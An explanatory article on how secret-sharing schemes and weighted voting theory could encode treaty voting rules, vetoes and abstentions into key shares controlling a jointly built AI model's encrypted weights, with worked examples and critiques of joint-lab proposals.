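# Encoding treaty voting rules and vetoes in cryptographic key shares

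## Secret sharing and the proposals to use it for joint control of AI

Secret sharing is a family of cryptographic methods for dividing a secret, usually a key, among several holders so that only certain groups of them can recover it. Cryptographers worked out the basic methods in the late 1970s and the 1980s, usually with bank vaults and missile launches as examples. More recently, a few writers on AI governance have proposed using secret sharing to control a powerful AI system that several states build together. Anyone with enough chips and a readable copy of the system's weights, the very large file of numbers that training produces, can run the system, even if a treaty forbids it. The states could encrypt the weights and split the decryption key among themselves. A member that lost a vote could not then go ahead alone, because it would lack the key.

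It is difficult to divide a key so that the shares match a treaty's voting rules. States seldom agree to one equal vote each. They usually weight votes by contribution, reserve vetoes, or require two majorities at once. Each of these rules needs a different distribution of key material, and for some rules no distribution works.

### Shamir's scheme

The best-known method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, uses the fact that it takes two points to determine a line. In an example where the secret is 7 and any two of three holders can recover it, a dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x, whose height at x = 0 is the secret. The first, second and third holders receive the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16 respectively. Together, the first and third holders can work out that the line rises 6 in two steps, or 3 per step, and subtract 3 from 10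 to get 7. Any other pair can recover the secret in a similar way.

A single holder should learn nothing about the secret, but with ordinary whole numbers one could. If the first holder knew that the slope was positive, a height of 10 would rule out every secret of 10 or more. So the dealer works modulo a prime number, here 17, keeping only the remainder after division by 17. Each possible secret from 0 to 16 then fits the first holder's number with exactly one slope. A secret of 12 goes with a slope of 15, since 12 + 15 = 27, which leaves a remainder of 10. Because the dealer chose the slope at random, all seventeen secrets remain equally likely, and the holder learns nothing. Real keys need a much larger prime, with about 77 digits for a 256-bit key, but the reasoning is the same.

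To require t holders out of n, the dealer replaces the line with the curve f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹, which any t points determine. Here s is the secret and the other coefficients are random. Holder i receives yᵢ = f(xᵢ). *PDLRecover* (2025), a recent application of the scheme to machine learning, gives the standard formula for recovering s. Each holder i in the group multiplies yᵢ by the product of xⱼ/(xⱼ − xᵢ) over every other holder j in the group, and the results add up to s. For the first and third holders above, the multipliers are 3/2 and −1/2, so the results are 15 and −8, which again add up to 7. A group with fewer than t points learns nothing about s, a property that *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* (2026) relies on to keep each factory's data from the others.

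### Shares, coalitions and access structures

A *share* is one member's piece of the secret data. An *authorized coalition* is a set of members whose shares are enough to unlock or authorize an action, and the *access structure* is the full list of such coalitions. In the example with three holders, the list consists of the three pairs and the whole group. The matching term for treaties is a *winning coalition*, a set of members whose yes votes pass a decision. Encoding a voting rule means finding shares whose authorized coalitions are exactly the treaty's winning coalitions.

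A voting rule, or access structure, is *monotone* if adding a member to a winning coalition never makes it lose. Key shares can express only monotone rules, because a coalition that can already reconstruct the key can ignore a new member's share. Conversely, Ito, Saito and Nishizeki showed in 1987, and Benaloh and Leichter by a different method in 1988, that every monotone rule has a secret-sharing scheme.

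A crude construction shows why. The dealer lists the smallest authorized coalitions, those that would no longer be authorized if any member left. For each one, the dealer splits the secret into random numbers that add up to it and gives one number to each member. Any authorized coalition holds at least one complete set of numbers and can add them up to recover the secret. Any other group lacks at least one number from each set, and because the dealer drew each set independently, combining the incomplete sets does not help the group recover the secret.

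The drawback of this crude method is the size of the shares. For ten members, any five of whom may act, there are 252 smallest coalitions. Each member belongs to 126 of them and must keep 126 numbers, whereas Shamir's scheme requires only one. For twenty members and a threshold of ten, each member must keep 92,378 numbers. Cryptographers have since found better constructions, but shares in the general ones they know still grow exponentially with the number of members. Storage is hardly an obstacle for a laboratory with a handful of member states, since even 92,378 numbers of 32 bytes each take up only about 3 megabytes, but officials may find it harder to check that every number went to the right ministry.

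In a *perfect* secret-sharing scheme, unauthorized groups know no more about the secret than outsiders do. Gustavus Simmons argued in *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* (1989) that each share in such a scheme must be at least as large as the secret. If a share contained less information than the secret, a group missing only that share could try all its possible values and narrow down the secret. Simmons called a scheme *ideal* when nobody has to keep more than this minimum, and noted that Benaloh had found access structures for which no ideal scheme exists.

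### Treaty-controlled actions

Simmons worked at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and had treaties in mind as well as banks. He considered multinational control of what he called "treaty controlled actions" one of the needs that simple thresholds could not meet. In the simplest case, two nations agree that nobody should be able to start some action unless both consent. Each sends a control team to the place where the action would begin, and the team enters its nation's input only in the circumstances the two nations have agreed on. Each nation decides how to organize its own team. Simmons mentioned the American two-man rule for nuclear weapons, under which two people must make the input together.

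For Simmons, this case is different because no party can stand in for another. A bank vice president may take the place of a senior teller, but no number of officials from one nation can give another nation's consent. A flat threshold handles this badly because it only counts shares, and the access structure also has to account for whose shares they are. If two nations hold three shares each and any four of the six are enough, one nation's full team needs only one turncoat from the other. One turncoat is not enough if the rule requires two of the three shares from each nation.

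In the same paper, Simmons wanted officers at a missile battery to receive their shares well before any crisis but learn nothing from them, even by pooling them all, until a superior sent one further share. He also wanted the superior to be able to withdraw the permission. This requires the enabling code to change with every delegation, used or not, and the missile to stop accepting the old code.

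### Setting up shares without a trusted dealer

All of this assumes a dealer who knows the secret and hands out the shares. States that need a cryptographic lock to hold one another to a treaty are unlikely to agree on a dealer. Ingemarsson and Simmons (1991), in *A Protocol to Set Up Shared Secret Schemes*, called the existing schemes "autocratic" for this reason, and remarked that commercial and international settings more often than not lack a party that everyone trusts.

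The protocol builds on a method already in use for unanimous consent. Two controllers of a vault each enter a secret random number, and the lock adds the two numbers digit by digit, dropping the carries, to set its combination. Neither controller knows the combination, so one acting alone has a one in 10ᵏ chance of opening a k-digit lock on the first attempt. The protocol generalizes this method in two steps. First, every party contributes a secret input, and the sum of the inputs becomes the shared secret, so all inputs are needed to recover it. Each party may then split its own input among others that it trusts to act in its place.

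Three states, X, Y and Z, can use this to set up the two-out-of-three rule of the earlier example. They work modulo 17 again and choose the inputs 5, 9 and 10, which add up to 24, or 7 modulo 17. X splits its 5 into 12 for Y and 10 for Z, which add up to 22, or 5 modulo 17. Y splits its 9 into 3 for X and 6 for Z. Z splits its 10 into 14 for X and 13 for Y.

| State | Its own input | Parts it received from the others |
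|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 3 from Y, 14 from Z |
| Y | 9 | 12 from X, 13 from Z |
| Z | 10 | 10 from X, 6 from Y |

If Z stays away, X and Y can still recover the secret, 7. They have their own inputs, 5 and 9, and each holds one half of Z's input. The halves are 14 and 13, which combine to make 10. X alone lacks one half of Y's input and one half of Z's, so X cannot rule out any value of the secret. The drawback is that each state now keeps three numbers, whereas a dealer would have given it one.

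The scheme is politically attractive because every party begins with a veto and gives it up only to coalitions it chooses. If Z trusted nobody, it could keep its input whole, and nothing would happen without it. Ingemarsson and Simmons argued that the parties can set up by themselves any scheme they would accept from a trusted dealer, at no greater risk of misuse.

The paper acknowledges that the protocol stops a party from gaining more power than the others granted it, but not from handing out worthless shares. A coalition could then believe it can recover the secret and find out too late that it cannot. In a treaty, this would give that party a hidden veto. The parties must also trust the mechanism that adds up their inputs, because it ends up with the full secret.

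### What the joint-lab proposals specify

Among the AI proposals, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) comes closest to a specification. It is a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means systems that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The note proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that ran communications satellites, with nine founding states: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

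Voting power is based on equity. The United States holds 52 percent, and the other founders hold 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent goes to countries in good standing, meaning those that don't train their own frontier models. The remaining 23 percent is for sale in stages, but companies that buy in do not get a vote. Most decisions need a simple majority. Major ones, including deployment and the release of weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The United States could therefore make ordinary decisions alone, and could block major ones but not pass them alone.

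Forethought proposes that, if technically feasible, the project encrypt the weights and distribute "parts" to the founding members, so that decryption requires the agreement of two-thirds of them, or six of the nine. The threshold is based on the number of founders and leaves out the equity vote. The method appears only in a footnote to the version that the philosopher William MacAskill posted under his own name, *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026), where he suggests Shamir's scheme "or a similar method". The stated purpose is to guard against defection by the United States, for example if it took full control of the data centres once AGI existed. The data centres would also have kill switches for the same purpose, available to the leadership of every founding member. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept these, and offers a milder variant in which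 each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy its own.

The note, which its author calls work in progress, understandably leaves much open. It is unclear whether the parts are shares of the model's weights or of an encryption key. By Simmons's argument, each share of the weights would have to be as large as the whole file, about 2 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, whereas a share of the key needs 32 bytes. The note does not specify who generates the key, what happens to the shares when a founder leaves, or who may handle readable weights during training and testing. The plain-English treaty in the appendix has no clause on keys. A companion note, *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, recommends fixed voting power for each country in the coalition. That would suit key shares well, since a change in voting power can mean dealing new shares. Selling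 equity in stages would suit them less well because it could change voting power.

Other blueprints for a joint laboratory do not go nearly this far. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue for a partnership of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with real AI capacity but too little to reach the frontier alone. They want rapid decisions, member-state oversight and operational autonomy for the appointed leadership. They set no voting rule and no arrangement for keys, and they leave the founding members to decide whether to license the models, deploy them centrally or release them openly. Open release would make splitting the keys pointless. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026) returned to the idea that August in *Access is Not Safety*, after the US government had ordered Anthropic in June to cut off foreign users from its Mythos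 5 model and then lifted the order on 1 July. Their partners would share costs, access and the main decisions, but they do not say how the partners would vote or what would bind a member that lost a vote.

The most careful work on which parties must sign which decisions comes from the neighbouring field of AI chip control. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe chips with a built-in processor that enforces an agreed set of rules. To change the rules, all of a small set of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must sign. A smaller fraction can extend the existing rules, so that a deadlock does not shut every chip down. Aarne and Petrie also consider weighted voting with a supermajority, but expect major states to bargain for a veto even then. These signatures authorize updates and do not decrypt anything, but the voting problem is much the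 same as for key shares.

There is little practical experience with joint control of a model. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, worked with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic to place a model and a biology dataset inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor whose contents outsiders cannot read. Each side could approve or deny the computations. The trial worked, but the model (GPT-2) and the dataset were both already public, and the control came from the enclave rather than from secret sharing. With only two parties, the trial also needed no voting rule beyond unanimity.

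### Only what remains locked

Key shares control access to a model's weights only while the weights are encrypted. Training produces them unencrypted, and a machine must decrypt them to run the model. Anyone who copies them at either point no longer needs the key. Under the Forethought plan, half the computing power would be in the United States, so the country that the key split is meant to restrain would also be the best placed to get around it.

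Better hardware can narrow the gap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes chips that encrypt weights during training, so that nobody can use the model outside an approved environment until an oversight body, or several parties jointly, grants the key. But the paper acknowledges that this does not prevent misuse by the laboratory itself, which can run the model inside that environment. The environment is also hard to secure. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), even the most advanced deployments of protected hardware depend on dozens of components, and an attacker who compromises any one of them can expose the weights, after which a thief could remove the model's safeguards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping weights at a few physical sites, under security that another party can check, and cites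 an estimate that protection against the most capable states could take many years.

In Simmons's missile battery, the commander could withdraw a permission because the missile itself would reject yesterday's code. A copied file of model weights has no such check. If the members of a joint laboratory vote to unlock a model and regret it a month later, new shares can protect the next model and the copies that are still encrypted, but not a copy that somebody has already taken.

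## Writing the treaty rule as a list of winning coalitions

Before anyone can deal out key shares, the members have to agree on exactly which coalitions the treaty allows to act. Treaties seldom list these coalitions. They set a percentage of the votes, a number of members or the consent of a named state, and often combine several of these requirements in one clause. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a self-described rough survey, collects many examples. In the Council of the International Seabed Authority, which deals with deep-sea mining, some decisions need two-thirds of the members and a majority in each of several chambers. The part of the World Bank that lends to the poorest countries needs three-fifths of its members, holding four-fifths of the voting power, to amend its rules. Under Intelsat's interim agreements,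 important decisions needed the votes of the United States plus another 12.5 percent, or only another 8.5 percent once 60 days had passed. The United States needed at least some European support to reach the 12.5 percent, but could get the 8.5 percent without any.

A given set of key shares either unlocks the weights or doesn't, so each treaty clause, including any about percentages or chambers, has to be rewritten as a list of coalitions. The list needs only the *minimal winning coalitions*, those that would lose if any one member left. These correspond to the smallest authorized coalitions in the crude construction above. Under a monotone rule, every winning coalition contains at least one minimal one, so the minimal ones determine the whole rule, as *Characterization of threshold functions* (Freixas, Freixas and Kurz, 2016) points out. A member that appears in all of them has a veto, and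 a member that appears in none has no influence, however many votes the treaty gives it.

### Three versions of two-thirds

The plan for an Intelsat-style AGI project shows how rules can end up inconsistent when nobody lists the winning coalitions. According to the summary of Forethought's note, major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders, while the rule for the key requires only two-thirds of the founders. In the note's draft treaty, major decisions need only two-thirds of the votes. These three rules have different winning coalitions, even though they all use a two-thirds threshold.

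If every percentage point of equity carries a vote, the United States, with 52 percent, can block any major decision under either version of the voting rule. It has no such veto over the key, because 28 of the 84 possible groups of six founders out of nine exclude it. Six of the other founders, with less than 15 percent of the votes between them, could therefore decrypt the weights over its objection.

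Some of this may be deliberate, since the plan aims to guard against American defection. But that only requires that the United States cannot decrypt alone, not that the others can decrypt without it.

A vote can also pass while the weights stay locked. Under the draft treaty, the United States needs about 15 more points for a major decision, and it could get them from countries that buy equity later, without any other founder's support. Four founders could then keep the weights locked by withholding their key parts, because the remaining five would be too few to unlock them.

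The assumption that every point carries a vote also matters. The note leaves open whether two-thirds means two-thirds of all equity or only of voting equity, which excludes whatever companies buy. If only voting equity counts and companies buy the entire 23 percent on sale, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 percent. Under the draft treaty, it could then make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. Under the version in the summary, it would still need five other founders.

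The author expects many of the specifics to be wrong. A mismatch between a summary and an appendix is easy to correct in a draft, but much harder once nine governments have signed a treaty that follows one version and hold key shares that follow the other.

### A six-member charter

This example uses an invented charter small enough to work through by hand. Its six members, A to F, hold 40, 20, 15, 12, 8 and 5 votes, 100 in total. Only yes votes count, so a member that abstains adds nothing. The charter covers four decisions, including whether to transfer the weights, which means giving a copy of them to someone else.

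| Decision | Rule in the charter | Minimal winning coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| Funding a training run | 65 votes | ABC, ABD, ABE, ABF, ACD, ACEF, ADEF |
| Deploying a model | 65 votes and four of the six members | A with any three others (10 coalitions) |
| Transferring weights | A, B, one of C and D, and one of E and F | ABCE, ABCF, ABDE, ABDF |
| Ordering a halt | Any two members | Every pair (15 coalitions) |

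Every coalition that can fund a training run must include A, because the other five members have only 60 votes between them. This gives A a veto that is not written in the charter. A needs 25 more votes. B brings 20, and any other member can supply the missing 5, so ABC, ABD, ABE and ABF all win. Without B, C and D together bring 27, so ACD wins. C brings only 23 with E and only 20 with F, so it needs both, which gives ACEF. D also needs both, and D, E and F together bring exactly 25, so ADEF wins. Of the 64 possible coalitions, counting the empty one, 21 can fund a training run, and these seven are the minimal ones.

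The list also shows that C's three extra votes over D and E's three extra votes over F make no difference to funding. Exchanging C and D throughout leaves the list unchanged, and so does exchanging E and F.

B has exactly as much say over deployment as F, although B has 20 votes and F has 5. The three smallest members, D, E and F, together bring the 25 votes that A needs, so A and any three others always have enough votes. The vote requirement's only effect is to make A's agreement necessary.

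With six members, the list fits on a sheet of paper, but longer lists soon become unwieldy. Freixas and colleagues count 210 minimal winning coalitions for the United Nations Security Council, where a resolution needs nine of the fifteen members, including all five permanent ones. Kurz (2020) explains in *Are weighted games sufficiently good for binary voting?* that, in the worst case, the number of coalitions to list grows exponentially with the number of voters, whereas a rule based on weights needs only one number per voter and a quota. It is therefore worth checking whether a list can be turned back into weights.

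### Testing whether weights exist

A rule is *weighted* if one can give each member a number and set a quota so that a coalition wins exactly when its members' numbers add up to at least the quota. These numbers need not be the votes in the treaty. The funding rule is already in this form, and the halting rule is weighted with one vote each and a quota of two. The deployment rule is also weighted, although its clause has two conditions. If A has 3 votes, the other five members have 1 each and the quota is 6, then A wins with any three others but loses with only two, and the other five lose without A.

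The Security Council's rule is also weighted, at least if one ignores abstentions. *One Person, One Vote?*, a textbook chapter on voting systems, shows how to find the weights. Each non-permanent member gets one vote and each permanent member gets x. The five permanent members and four others must reach the quota, and four permanent members with all ten others must fall short of it. This requires 4x + 10 to be less than 5x + 4, so x must be more than 6. A weight of 7 works, with a quota of 39.

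No such search will succeed for the transfer rule, and a test devised by the mathematicians Alan Taylor and William Zwicker shows why. The test starts with any number of winning coalitions, possibly with repeats, and lets members move between them in any way. A rule is weighted exactly when no such trade can leave all the coalitions losing. Taylor and Zwicker proved this in 1992, and the computer scientist C. C. Elgot had proved a similar result in 1960.

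The easy half of the theorem is that a rule with weights survives every trade. Each winning coalition starts at or above the quota. A trade only moves members between coalitions, so their combined weight stays the same and they cannot all end up below the quota. The converse, that a rule which survives every trade must have weights, takes a much longer proof.

Under the charter, ABCE and ABDF can both transfer weights. If they exchange E and D, they become ABCD and ABEF, which both lose because ABCD has neither E nor F and ABEF has neither C nor D. No single set of weights and quota can produce these results. The two winning coalitions would together need at least twice the quota and the two losing ones less than that, but each pair contains A and B twice and every other member once, so the totals are equal. In the charter's own votes, the winning coalitions have 83 and 77 and the losing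 ones have 87 and 73, and each pair adds up to 160.

The same exchange shows that neither D nor E ranks above the other. E is more useful than D to a coalition that already has A, B and C, because it fills the missing place, but D is more useful to one that has A, B and F. Weights always put members in order, so they cannot reproduce this rule. Hameed and Slinko (2013), in *A Characterization of Ideal Weighted Secret Sharing Schemes*, take this kind of exchange from voting theory and use it to identify access structures whose members cannot be ranked.

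Testing one-for-one swaps does not detect every rule that cannot be written with weights. An amendment to the Canadian constitution needs seven of the ten provinces, which together must have at least half of the population. The provinces can be ranked, and no one-for-one swap turns two winning coalitions into two losing ones. Freixas and colleagues give a two-for-one trade that does, using an old census. One winning coalition is Quebec, British Columbia, Alberta, Saskatchewan, Manitoba, Nova Scotia and New Brunswick. Another is Ontario, Newfoundland, Prince Edward Island and the last four provinces of the first coalition. If the first coalition gives up British Columbia and Alberta in exchange for Ontario, both coalitions lose. The first still has enough people but is down to six provinces, and the second's eight provinces have only 37 percent of the population.

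Canada also shows that a list can go out of date while the treaty stays the same. On the old census, Quebec and the six smallest provinces had half of the population, in round figures, and could pass an amendment. On the 2016 figures reproduced in *One Person, One Vote?*, they have 36.5 percent and can no longer pass one. If a joint laboratory tied votes to population or investment, its members would have to check the list each time those figures were revised, and deal new shares whenever the list changed.

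The trades one has to check depend on the number of voters. Freixas and colleagues report that every rule with up to three voters is weighted, and that with up to five, checking swaps between two coalitions is enough to find every rule that isn't. With up to eight, it is enough to check all trades between two coalitions, including uneven ones like the Canadian example. This is no longer enough at nine voters, because some unweighted rules pass every check of trades among three coalitions and fail only with four. Checking trades between two coalitions is therefore enough for the six-member charter, but not for a body with nine founders.

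For larger bodies, a computer can search for the weights using linear programming. It treats them as unknowns, requires every winning coalition to outweigh every losing one, and either finds a solution or establishes that none exists. *Weighted and Roughly Weighted Simple Games* (2009) uses the term *certificate of non-weightedness* for a trade that turns winning coalitions into losing ones. One certificate proves that no such weights exist, so a delegation that doubts the software can check the four coalitions ABCE, ABDF, ABCD and ABEF against the charter in a minute.

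Many mathematically possible voting rules are not weighted. Kurz counts 28 rules for four voters, of which 25 are weighted. For larger bodies, he counts only rules whose members can be ranked. With six voters, 1,111 of those 1,171 rules are weighted. With eight, 2.7 million of 16.2 million are, and with nine, fewer than one in 280. Negotiators do not pick rules at random, and many real voting rules are weighted, but a clause with several conditions may not be, even when the body is small.

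Kurz thinks a close approximation would probably be good enough if only each member's influence matters. For each rankable rule with seven or eight voters, he looked for the weighted rule with the most similar distribution of influence, using two standard measures. Even in the worst case, no member's share of influence had to differ by more than two percentage points.

A lock has to meet a stricter standard, because it must open for every coalition the treaty authorizes and for no others. Suppose the charter's drafters replaced the transfer clause with a simpler one that required A, B and any two of the other four. That rule is weighted, and like the original it treats C, D, E and F alike. But it would also let ABCD transfer the weights, which the drafters may have wanted to prevent if C and D are close allies.

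### The dimension of a rule

Although no single set of weights expresses the transfer rule, two sets together can. The first gives A and B two votes each, C and D one each, and E and F none, with a quota of five. A coalition reaches five only if it includes A, B and at least one of C and D. The second set keeps the same quota and the same votes for A and B, but gives E and F one vote each and C and D none. A coalition that passes under both sets therefore includes A, B, at least one of C and D, and at least one of E and F, as the charter requires.

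The *dimension* of a rule is the smallest number of weighted rules such that a coalition wins under the rule exactly when it wins under all of them. *Growth of Dimension in Complete Simple Games* (2016) credits the definition to Taylor and Zwicker. A weighted rule has dimension one. The transfer rule has dimension two, since the trade between ABCE and ABDF shows that no single weighted rule can express it. The dimension depends on which coalitions win, not on how the clause is worded, so the deployment rule has dimension one even though its clause states two conditions.

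Every monotone rule has a dimension, and the proof shows how to build the rule from weighted rules. It uses the largest losing coalitions, those that would win if any other member joined. For the transfer rule these are BCDEF, ACDEF, ABCD and ABEF. A coalition wins exactly when it includes at least one member missing from each of them. BCDEF is missing only A, ACDEF is missing only B, ABCD is missing E and F, and ABEF is missing C and D. Requiring at least one of a set of members is a weighted rule that gives each of them one vote, gives everyone else none and sets a quota of one. The method therefore gives four weighted rules, which are the four requirements in the charter's clause. The dimension is never greater than the number of largest losing coalitions, but it can be lower, as it is here.

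Weighted rules can also be joined with "or" instead of "and". *Dimension of the Lisbon voting rules in the EU Council* (2015) defines the *co-dimension* as the smallest number of weighted rules needed when they are joined this way. The transfer rule also has co-dimension two. A coalition wins if it has A, B, C and one of E and F, or if it has A, B, D and one of E and F.

Most real rules with a known dimension have a low one. Kober and Weltge (2020), in *Improved lower bound on the dimension of the EU council's voting rules*, list the American federal legislative system and the Canadian amendment rule at two and Hong Kong's Legislative Council at three, while the Council of the European Union needs at least 8 weighted rules and at most 24. Finding the exact dimension can be very hard. *Growth of Dimension in Complete Simple Games* cites a proof that deciding whether a rule written as k weighted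 rules has dimension exactly k is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Drafters usually don't need the exact figure. If a treaty sets separate quotas that must all be met, one weighted rule per quota is enough, and using fewer rules would only save some shares.

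## Voting rules that key shares cannot express

The six-member charter counts only yes votes and compares them with fixed numbers, such as 65 votes or four members. Many treaties instead compare yes votes with no votes, let a member abstain without blocking, or treat silence as agreement. Key shares cannot reproduce these rules exactly, but they can approximate some of them.

Drafters can check whether key shares can express a clause before anyone generates a key. The clause must meet two conditions. First, the set of members who hand over their shares must determine the outcome, whatever the other members do and whatever the motion is about. Second, adding a share must never turn a decision that passes into one that fails. All four decisions in the charter meet both conditions. A rule that passes a motion when more members vote for it than against it does not meet the first. If three of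 seven members vote yes, the motion passes against two opponents but fails against four, even though the same three members handed over their shares in both cases.

### Why a "no" cannot count

Key shares can express only monotone rules because a coalition with enough shares to recover the key can ignore any additional shares or objections. Suppose that A, B and C hold enough shares, and that D objects. They can ignore anything D sends, whether a share or a signed protest, and recover the key from their own shares. The same argument applies to any authorized coalition and any number of opponents, so *Infinite Secret Sharing* (2013) makes monotonicity part of the definition of an access structure.

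The argument assumes only that the coalition's members can keep their shares and calculate with them in private. Under that assumption, D can oppose the others only by withholding something they need. If they need nothing from D, its objection has no effect on the lock. The argument does not depend on Shamir's scheme or on anyone's computing power.

Some cryptographic protocols do count a "no", but they only announce a result and do not lock anything. *Experimental implementation of secure anonymous protocols on an eight-user quantum network* (2020) describes one for anonymous vetoes. Each participant enters a 1 to veto and a 0 otherwise, and the result is a 1 if anybody vetoed. The protocol runs several rounds, with a different participant going last in each ordering, because two vetoes would cancel out if it only checked whether the sum of the entries was odd. It also counts a refusal to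 take part as a veto. The participants must agree beforehand to accept the result. Members of a joint laboratory who held enough shares could still decrypt the weights after a veto was announced.

### Votes cast and attendance quorums

Key shares cannot express the most common voting rule in international organisations. Forethought's survey quotes the legal scholar Stephen Zamora, who wrote in 1980 that most organisations need a majority of the members for a quorum and a majority of the votes cast for most decisions. The UN General Assembly decides important questions by two-thirds of the members "present and voting", and its rules of procedure treat abstaining members as not voting.

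In a body of seven, Zamora's rule requires at least four members to attend and more yes votes than no votes. Suppose three members attend and vote yes. If nobody else comes, the motion fails for lack of a quorum. If one or two opponents come and vote no, it passes. If three or four opponents come and vote no, it fails. An opponent's attendance can therefore help or hurt the motion, depending on how many others attend, and no set of key shares can reproduce that.

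A quorum is easier to encode when the treaty also requires a fixed number of yes votes. The dealer can then give each member an attendance share as well as a yes share. To enforce both requirements, the dealer splits the key into two random numbers that add up to it. Any four attendance shares recover one number, and the required number of yes shares recovers the other. Members are supposed to hand over their attendance shares when they arrive, however they intend to vote. But a member can attend and withhold its attendance share, so opponents could prevent a quorum without leaving the room.

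### Silence and reverse consensus

Diplomats often use a silence procedure, in which a chair circulates a draft that takes effect unless somebody objects by a deadline. The World Trade Organization applies much the same principle in meetings. Under its *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, the Dispute Settlement Body decides by consensus, which a footnote defines as the absence of a formal objection from any member present, so members at the meeting can agree by doing nothing and absent members cannot block a decision.

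Key shares cannot express the WTO's rule, under which an objection blocks a decision but silence does not. A member who does nothing contributes no share, so if the lock needed a share from every member, a silent delegation would block the decision as if it had objected. A lock that could open without that delegation's share would open even if the delegation objected.

Deadlines raise the same problem. A WTO member has ten days to reply to a request for consultations. If it doesn't, the complaining member may directly request a panel to hear the dispute. The lack of a reply has a legal effect, but it doesn't produce the missing key share.

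The WTO's rule for setting up these panels is usually called reverse consensus. The Dispute Settlement Body must establish a panel by the second meeting that has the request on its agenda, unless it decides by consensus not to. The complaining member can block that consensus by objecting, so in practice any complainant that persists will get a panel.

Key shares can reproduce a single member's power to insist if the dealer gives every member the whole key. They cannot reproduce the procedure around that power, because each copy of the key works immediately, without a complaint or a meeting. This would be reckless if the key opened the weights, though it might be acceptable if the key opened the laboratory's safety logs.

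Key shares also cannot express a rule that an action goes ahead unless members object. A machine has to start such an action by itself, and the members' shares can at most stop it.

### Rules that depend on the case

Article 27 of the United Nations Charter, in *Chapter V* on the Security Council, sets two voting thresholds. Procedural decisions need nine yes votes. All other decisions need nine yes votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". The same nine members may therefore win a procedural vote and lose a substantive one. In 1945, the four governments that sponsored the conference that drafted the Charter declared that deciding which kind of vote applies also needed the permanent members' consent.

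A share is a number, and it works the same way whatever the motion is about. The usual remedy is to create a separate key, with its own shares, for each kind of decision. This works when the decisions lead to technically different actions, such as signing a payment and decrypting a file, but not when two decisions need the same key.

Under the charter, for example, A, C, D and E may deploy a model but may not transfer its weights without B's agreement. If deployment means recovering the key to the weights, these four members can decrypt the weights and send them to anyone. The charter's transfer rule would then have no effect, since A and any three other members could recover the key.

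If a treaty lets different coalitions use one key under different conditions, each of those coalitions can use it under any conditions. Under Intelsat's interim rule, the United States needed fewer additional votes once 60 days had passed. Key shares could not have enforced that wait, because shares that met the lower requirement on day 60 would also have met it on day one.

Article 27(3) also requires that, when the Council makes recommendations on the peaceful settlement of a dispute under Chapter VI of the Charter, any party to that dispute abstain. A permanent member therefore has a veto in some cases but not in others. No dealer can arrange this in advance. Shares that let the other members act without Russia when it is a party to the dispute would let them do so at any time, but if the shares always required Russia's consent, it could block decisions on its own disputes.

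The Council has had trouble applying this duty even without cryptography. On 15 March 2014, Russia vetoed a draft resolution that would have declared the coming referendum in Crimea invalid. Sievers and Daws (2017), in *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)*, place the draft within Chapter VI because it called for a settlement through dialogue. They found that no member argued at the meeting that Russia had to abstain. Australia raised the duty that October, possibly with the Russian veto in mind, and Ukraine complained in 2016 that members "blatantly ignored" it. A chair or a court could in principle rule that a state is a party to a dispute and disregard its vote, but the ruling would not supply that state's key share if the decision depended on it.

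### A second share for members that do not object

Abstentions are easier to accommodate. The Council does not treat a permanent member's abstention as a veto, although Article 27(3) appears to require yes votes from all five permanent members and some early commentators read it that way. *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) traces the practice to April 1946, when the Soviet Union abstained on a draft about Spain. Its representative remarked that a negative vote would have made adoption impossible, and the Council adopted the draft. The International Court of Justice endorsed the practice in 1971, writing that to block a resolution, a permanent member "has only to cast a negative vote".

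In January 2020, the Council adopted resolution 2504, on aid deliveries into Syria, with the votes of France and the ten elected members. The other four permanent members abstained. In the Council's early years, at least one permanent member had to vote yes, because the Council had only six elected members and the threshold was seven votes, according to an official United Nations study of Article 27. Since the Council's enlargement, the ten elected members can reach the threshold of nine without any permanent member's vote.

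A lock can allow for this if members have more than one share. A *non-objection share* is a second share that a member releases when it votes yes or abstains, and withholds when it votes no. For a simple majority of votes cast among n members, each member gets two shares of a single Shamir scheme, and the quota is n + 1 shares. A yes vote releases both shares, an abstention releases one and a no vote releases none.

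To see why this works, let y be the number of yes votes, z the number of no votes and a the number of abstentions. The members release 2y + a shares. If everyone takes part, a equals n − y − z, so the total is n + y − z. It reaches n + 1 exactly when y is greater than z. For seven members, the quota is 8:

| Yes | No | Abstaining | Absent | Shares released | Lock | Majority of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
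| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 | Opens | Passes |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | Stays shut | Fails |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 8 | Opens | Passes |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | Stays shut | Passes |

The first three rows match the treaty rule. The last does not, because the two absent members released nothing.

This is consistent with the proof that a "no" cannot count, because the opponents block the motion by keeping shares that the others need, not by contributing something that cancels a yes vote. The rule is monotone in shares but not in voters.

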